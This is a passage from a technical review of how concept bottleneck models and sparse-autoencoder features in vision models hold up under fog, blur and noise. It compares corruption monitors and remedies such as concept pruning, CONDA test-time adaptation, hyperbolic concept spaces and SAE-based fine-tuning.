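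For most uses, Guérin and colleagues' criterion is better, because a monitor that rejects every foggy picture is not much help to a model that works in fog. But their criterion doesn't cover the model's explanation. In fog, a CBM can name the right species but list the wrong reasons, which would mislead a biologist who relies on the list to record plumage. A monitor should raise an alarm in such a case even though the prediction is correct.

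The monitor should raise an alarm when a listed concept no longer matches what is visible, rather than whenever the order of the concepts changes, because many changes in order are harmless. Testing this would again require people to judge the corrupted pictures.

False alarms are easier to tolerate in a monitor for explanations, because the response to an alarm could be mild. The system could still give the species name but hide the list of concepts or mark it as unreliable.

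### Are named features better than simpler signals?

A named feature could make an alarm easier to understand without detecting corruption better than the raw activation. Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with KNN, which measures how close an activation is to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Both improved when they used earlier layers. KNN improved more, whether it used sparse features or raw activations, but SAID still had the higher AUROC. SAID also needs less storage because it keeps one average per class and layer instead of a large set of training activations.

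This comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the sparse features, since the two methods also compute their scores differently. SHE is a closer comparison because it also compares an image with a stored average for the predicted class, but it uses raw activations from a single layer. On unfamiliar content, SAID beat SHE by 3.5 points on the ViT and 2.1 on ResNet-50. SAID's use of several layers could account for some or all of that lead. A fair test would apply SAID's formula to raw activations from the same layers.

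*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) gives some independent support for sparse features. It compares an image's pattern of active features with the typical pattern for a class, and reports the lowest miss rates yet on several benchmarks. Its AUROCs are competitive but not the best, so its advantage depends on the metric.

SAID's seven competitors all use the network's activations or outputs. For fog and noise, it may be more important to compare SAID with a method that measures the picture directly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a simple image check on a system that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The check computes each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these lies outside the range seen in nearly all the training images.

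They compared it with a monitor that checks whether the network's internal values for each detected runway fall inside boxes drawn around the values from correct detections. The shares below, calculated from their results, show how many wrong and how many correct results each monitor rejected.

| Test pictures | Results that were wrong | Image check: wrong, correct rejected | Internal monitor: wrong, correct rejected |
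|---|---|---|---|
| No added corruption | 20% | 20%, 19% | 20%, 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37%, 41% | 21%, 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96%, 94% | 27%, 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16%, 22% | 16%, 18% |
| Light Gaussian noise | 32% | 100%, almost 100% | 12%, 17% |

The image check detects heavy fog and noise very well, but it rejects nearly all foggy pictures, including those the model handles correctly. Dario and colleagues accept this because they consider such conditions rare, though they say none of their monitors leaves the system available often enough for safety-critical use. The check missed most frosted-glass blur, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges.

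The internal monitor was more useful on pictures without added corruption, where it caught as many errors with fewer than half the false rejections. Under blur and noise, it rejected correct results slightly more often than wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks only the runways the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway.

This internal monitor's poor results show that access to the network's activations isn't enough to beat four simple measurements. The monitor didn't use named features, so SAID could still do well. The simple measurements should be the baseline for detecting heavy noise or fog. Features are more likely to help with corruptions that leave those measurements normal, or in deciding which corrupted pictures the model can still handle. For example, a brightness check might needlessly reject the very bright photographs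 that the models in Baek and colleagues' tests classified well.

People can also understand an alarm that uses none of the network's features. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor to predict a driving system's errors from the weather, the scene, the time of day and properties of the image. Its rules refer to examples such as a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67, where the system was reliable. On their driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. A driver can act on a warning about night and low contrast more easily than on one about a weak "blue feathers" feature. Such a warning describes when the system tends to fail, but it can't show which of the model's concepts have stopped working in a particular picture.

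## Can the features be made more stable?

The features can be made somewhat more stable, though most of the evidence concerns accuracy rather than whether the features keep their meaning. Researchers have tried four remedies: dropping the concepts that corruption disturbs most, adapting a deployed model to new conditions, arranging concepts in a differently shaped space, and fine-tuning the encoder while preserving its sparse features.

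| Remedy | What it changes | Data it needs | Result on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping unstable concepts | the list of concepts and the final layer | labelled clean images and simulated corrupted copies | higher accuracy |
| Adapting during use | the concept directions and the final layer | unlabelled images from the new conditions, plus stored class statistics | higher accuracy for two of three models |
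| Hyperbolic concept space | the encoder and the rule that activates a concept | an encoder trained for this space | higher accuracy for most corruptions, and active concepts that change less |
| Preserving sparse features | the encoder's weights | labelled images for fine-tuning and an SAE of the original model | untested |

None of these studies had people check whether the concepts still matched what was visible in the corrupted pictures.

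### Dropping the concepts that move most

Zhang and colleagues rank concepts by their shift score, which is the average absolute change in a concept's value between the clean and corrupted copies of a photograph, across all ten corruption types and five severities. For DCBM, they use the values before the softmax, because the softmax makes each concept's value depend on the others.

Most concepts shift by similar amounts, but a minority shift much further. Among DCBM's 2,048 ImageNet concepts, the most common shift is about 0.05 and the largest are about 0.12. The other two models have the same lopsided distribution. DCBM's concepts are image crops, and the stable ones are mostly large, sharp, roughly square crops of whole objects, while the fragile ones are small, thin and low-resolution.

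To test whether removing the fragile concepts helps, Zhang and colleagues dropped those with the highest shift scores and trained a new linear head on clean images, leaving the encoder and the remaining concept directions unchanged. They compared the result with the original model and with heads trained on random subsets of the same size. The accuracies below are averages over the ten corruptions at severity 3, and the changes are in percentage points.

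| | Concepts kept | Original accuracy | Change with the most stable concepts | Change with random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet: Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet: Post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| CUB: DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| CUB: Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | +3.2 | −1.2 |
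| CUB: Post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | +1.8 | −2.1 |

Random subsets did worse than the full set at every size tested, so the gain comes from removing the right concepts and not from having fewer. Pruning lowered scores on clean images by 0.2 to 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc CBM on CUB, which lost 1.6 points and gained only 1.8 on corrupted images.

A deployed camera may encounter a corruption that nobody simulated, so Zhang and colleagues also computed the shift scores from nine corruption types and tested the pruned model on the tenth. On CUB, DCBM's gain fell only from 9.5 to 9.0 points, but Label-free CBM's fell from 3.2 to 1.8. This is a fairly easy test because several of the ten corruptions are similar. For example, when salt-and-pepper noise is left out, the scores still reflect dead pixels and Gaussian noise. Rankings based on a single corruption type correlated with the average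 ranking at only 0.65 to 0.71, so pruning based on fog alone could keep concepts that fail under blur.

Pruning requires a new head. When the researchers fixed the fragile concepts at their clean averages and kept the old head, accuracy collapsed because the head's weights had been fitted to the full set of concepts. But the way the new head is trained can distort the comparison. Heads trained on the full set with one standard recipe scored 4.4 to 10.6 points lower than the original models on corrupted ImageNet images, and pruning would have looked much more effective against that baseline. The researchers avoided this by using each model's original recipe, after checking that it reproduced the original accuracy.

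Some of DCBM's fragility comes from its low-resolution crops. CLIP resizes each crop so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, and about half of the ImageNet concepts came from crops that were enlarged. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels and recomputed their directions, the median shift score rose from 0.044 to 0.106. A plausible explanation is that a direction taken from a blurry crop partly represents blur, so blurring any photograph moves its embedding along that direction. This would fit their finding that crop size matters a lot under blur and noise but little when parts of the picture are missing.

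With only 200 concepts, choosing the most stable ones gave 4.7 points more accuracy on corrupted images than choosing at random. Choosing the largest crops gave 2.5 points more than random, so about half the benefit is available without simulating any corruption. Neither small model matched the full one. Still, sets pruned from a larger one scored 5.6 to 12.9 points higher than sets built at the same size from the start, so pruning is the better way to get a small set.

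It's less clear how pruning affects the explanations. A concept can have a low shift score because it is easy to see in fog, or because its value never depended on the part it names, as with the tail concepts that some models infer from the head. A concept with the same value for every photograph would have a perfect shift score of 0 but be useless. Dividing the shift by the concept's standard deviation on clean images would avoid rewarding such concepts, but Zhang and colleagues did this only for Post-hoc CBM on CUB, where the directions had no common scale.

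Favouring crops of whole objects may also make the explanations less informative. A crop of an entire blue jay may be more stable under corruption than a crop of its wing, but a user who already has the answer "blue jay" learns little from seeing the whole bird.

The linear probe without named concepts is still more accurate than the best pruned model. It reached 56.7% on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 54.3% for the pruned model, and 59.1% on CUB, compared with 52.6%. Pruning therefore recovers only part of the accuracy lost by using named concepts.

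### Adapting a model during use

Whereas pruning happens before deployment, *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) introduces CONDA, a method that adapts a CBM after deployment using the unlabelled images it receives. CONDA distinguishes two kinds of shift. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, alters the pixels but should not change the distribution of concept scores, so the scores need correcting if it does. A concept-level shift changes which concepts appear with a class, as when waterbirds stand in front of land instead of water. The concept scores may then still be correct, but the final layer has to use them differently.

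CONDA starts by guessing the class of each new image. It takes the guess from zero-shot CLIP or from a linear probe trained on the original data, whichever is more confident. It then makes three adjustments, one batch of images at a time:

1. It changes the concept directions so that the scores look more like those of clean images from the guessed class.
2. It retrains the final layer to predict the guessed classes.
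3. It adds a few new concept directions, with a final layer of their own, in case the original list was missing something.

The first adjustment relies on the average $\mu_y$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$ of the concept scores for each class $y$, which someone has to store before deployment. For an image with concept scores $v$, the squared distance

$$D_y=(v-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma_y^{-1}(v-\mu_y)$$

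measures how unusual those scores are for class $y$. CONDA tries to make this distance small for the guessed class compared with the other classes, while a penalty keeps the concept directions close to their original positions.

Choi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C with a larger version of CLIP, which other researchers had already fine-tuned to resist adversarial perturbations.

| | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrupted images, with CONDA |
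|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 95.2% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| CBM with automatically learned concepts | 96.3% | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| Linear probe | 93.3% | 84.1% | not applicable |

All three models ended up close to the linear probe in accuracy, probably because it supplied many of the guessed labels. Learning from those labels helps a model that is less accurate than the probe and harms one that is more accurate. On CIFAR-100-C, the first two models again improved, by two to three points, and the third again got worse, by 1.5 points.

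The paper's largest improvement came on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the backgrounds change but the images aren't corrupted. Post-hoc CBM rose there from 32.0% to 60.7%. When the backgrounds changed, retraining only the final layer worked about as well as making all three of CONDA's adjustments, or better. Under low-level shifts, adjusting only the concept directions worked better than making all three, so this simplest version of CONDA may be the best one for a camera in fog.

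That version could still produce misleading explanations. It pulls the scores towards what is typical of the guessed class, so a jay whose wing has disappeared in fog could regain a high "blue wing" score because most jays have blue wings. If the guess is wrong, it pulls the scores towards another bird's concepts. The effect on any single image is limited, since all images share the same directions and the penalty limits how far they move. But the directions keep their names as they move, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the names still fit.

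Choi and colleagues use Waterbirds to show how explanations change. After adaptation, land-related concepts counted in favour of "waterbird". That matches the new photographs, but standing on land is a poor reason to call something a waterbird. The five added concepts were more promising, since an automatic captioning method linked three of them to feathers, wings and beaks, which the original list had lacked.

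*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) addresses the risk to the concepts more directly, by amplifying useful concepts that respond too weakly and masking confusing ones that respond when they shouldn't. According to the paper, adapting a concept bottleneck model while keeping its concept predictions faithful is unexplored.

*PISA* (He, Yang and Wang, 2026) adapts object detectors so that their activations on a corrupted image move towards an estimate of what they would be on the clean image. This raised the average precision of the detector LLMDet on corrupted COCO photographs from 31.1% to 34.5%. If the estimates are good, concept directions fitted to clean activations might also work better on the adapted ones, but the study measured only detection.

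### Giving the concepts a hierarchy

In an ordinary CBM, "bird" and "blue jay" are separate directions, so an image can activate "blue jay" without activating "bird". *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) places concepts in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits a hierarchy, whose number of branches also grows exponentially with depth. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre, and specific ones further out.

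Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and an image activates the concept if it lies inside the cone or close enough to it. With the paper's settings, the cone of concept $i$ has a half-angle of

$$\omega_i=\arcsin\frac{0.253}{\|c_i\|},$$

where $\|c_i\|$ is the length of the concept's vector, which grows with distance from the centre. General concepts therefore have wider cones. If $\phi_i$ is the angle between the cone's axis and the line from the concept to the image, the activation is

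$$a_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \eta-\frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how far outside the cone an image may lie, and was 1.4 for CIFAR-100.

Suppose the "bird" feature has a half-angle of 60° and stays active up to 84° from its axis, while "blue jay" has a half-angle of 30° and stays active up to 42°. If fog moves a clear photograph from 38° to 48° from both axes, "blue jay" switches off but "bird" stays on. This would be a sensible response if the fog made the species unrecognisable.

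Uyterlinde and colleagues compared the active concepts in clean images with those in the corrupted copies from CIFAR-100-C. Label-free CBM gives every concept some score, so they added a threshold that left it with the same average number of active concepts as the hyperbolic model. At severity 1, the hyperbolic model's Jaccard overlap averaged about 0.3 higher than Label-free CBM's, which fell as low as 0.3 under noise. The hyperbolic model was also more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions. At severity 5, its overlap still averaged above 0.7, about 0.35 higher than Label-free CBM's.

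This is the most direct evidence that any of the four remedies stabilises the concepts, but an overlap of 0.7 may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a model activates 100 concepts for every photograph, and 80 of them are always the same. Then any two photographs, however different, have an overlap of at least

$$\frac{80}{100+100-80}\approx 0.67 .$$

Wide cones make this kind of overlap more likely, and matching the average number of active concepts doesn't prevent it. Uyterlinde and colleagues reduced the problem by removing roughly the most general fifth of the concepts from both models. Measuring the overlap between unrelated clean photographs would show how much remains, just as unrelated photographs provide the baseline for CLIP's cosine similarity.

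The hyperbolic model was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, reaching 72.2%, while Label-free CBM reached 67.9% or 69.5%, depending on which of two encoders trained on the same data it used. The hyperbolic model's higher accuracy on corrupted images therefore doesn't necessarily mean that corruption reduced its accuracy less. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the hyperbolic space from that of the new activation rule.

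Converting an existing CLIP model doesn't work either. Its embeddings all have the same length, so in hyperbolic space they sit at the same distance from the centre and every cone has the same width. The method needs an encoder trained with a hierarchy. The one used here, HyCoCLIP, was trained on 20 million image–caption pairs, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP.

The approach also suits some features better than others. On clean CUB photographs, the hyperbolic model classified only 45.3% correctly, compared with 58.7% for a linear probe on the same encoder. Bird species differ in details such as wing colour, which don't form much of a hierarchy, so features like "blue feathers" may benefit least.

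### Preserving sparse features during fine-tuning

A feature can also drift when the model changes, even if the images stay the same. An engineer might name the sparse features of CLIP, fine-tune the encoder for a new task, and keep using the old names. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* measures how many features survive fine-tuning. A top-k SAE trained on the original CLIP serves as a fixed dictionary for every fine-tuned version. It has 2,048 features, 16 of which are active for each image.

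| Version of CLIP | Active features kept | Variance unexplained by the SAE | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on four shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.22 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19% | 1.28 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 43% | 0.65 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in the embedding | 67% | 0.23 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 0.25 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

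WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. SAE-FT is the paper's own method, which adds a penalty to the usual training objective. Let $\Delta a$ be the change in an image's embedding since fine-tuning began and $\Delta z$ the change in its sparse features. The penalty is

$$\lambda_1\|\Delta a-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z\|_2^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,z_k^{\text{old}}=0}|z_k^{\text{new}}| ,$$

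where $p$ is the number of features, $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds their directions, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each part. The first part discourages changes that the SAE can't express. The second discourages features that were inactive in the original model. Because the SAE always keeps exactly 16 features active, preventing new ones from appearing also prevents old ones from disappearing.

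The model can still change the strength of the old features. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest feature responded to schooners and its second strongest to pirate ships. SAE-FT reversed their order without switching either off, and the model then answered correctly.

The 19% for ordinary fine-tuning probably overstates the loss of meaning. The SAE's unexplained variance on the new embeddings was 1.28, which means it reconstructed them worse than a constant average would have. The fine-tuned model may still encode many of the missing concepts in directions that the old SAE can't capture. Linear probes refitted to the new embeddings could show how many. Either way, the old feature names no longer work for the fine-tuned model.

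Keeping more of the features made little difference to accuracy. WiSE-FT kept 43% of them and SAE-FT kept 78%, but their average accuracies on the shifted datasets differ by only 0.2 points. A simple penalty on any change in the embedding did almost as well as SAE-FT, and the paper calls SAE-FT's gain over it marginal. The gap was larger on wildlife photographs, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 out of 100 and the simple penalty scored 34.7, but SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across training runs. The two methods tied on satellite images.

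SAE-FT's performance also depends on the choice of SAE. Accuracy on hard photographs fell from 52.6% to 46.3% when the SAE used 32 active features instead of 16, though the penalty strength was not retuned.

The four shifted datasets contain new photographs, hard photographs, sketches and artistic renditions, not simulated fog, blur or noise. The features in the table drifted because fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so their survival doesn't show that they would survive fog or other image corruptions.

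Researchers could try the same idea on corrupted images by penalising features that are active in a foggy copy but not in the clean original. This would target feature drift directly, whereas Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy without making the features noticeably more stable. The penalty would need an exception for features that ought to appear, such as "fog". It could also do harm by training the encoder to keep "blue feathers" active in pictures where the blue is no longer visible.
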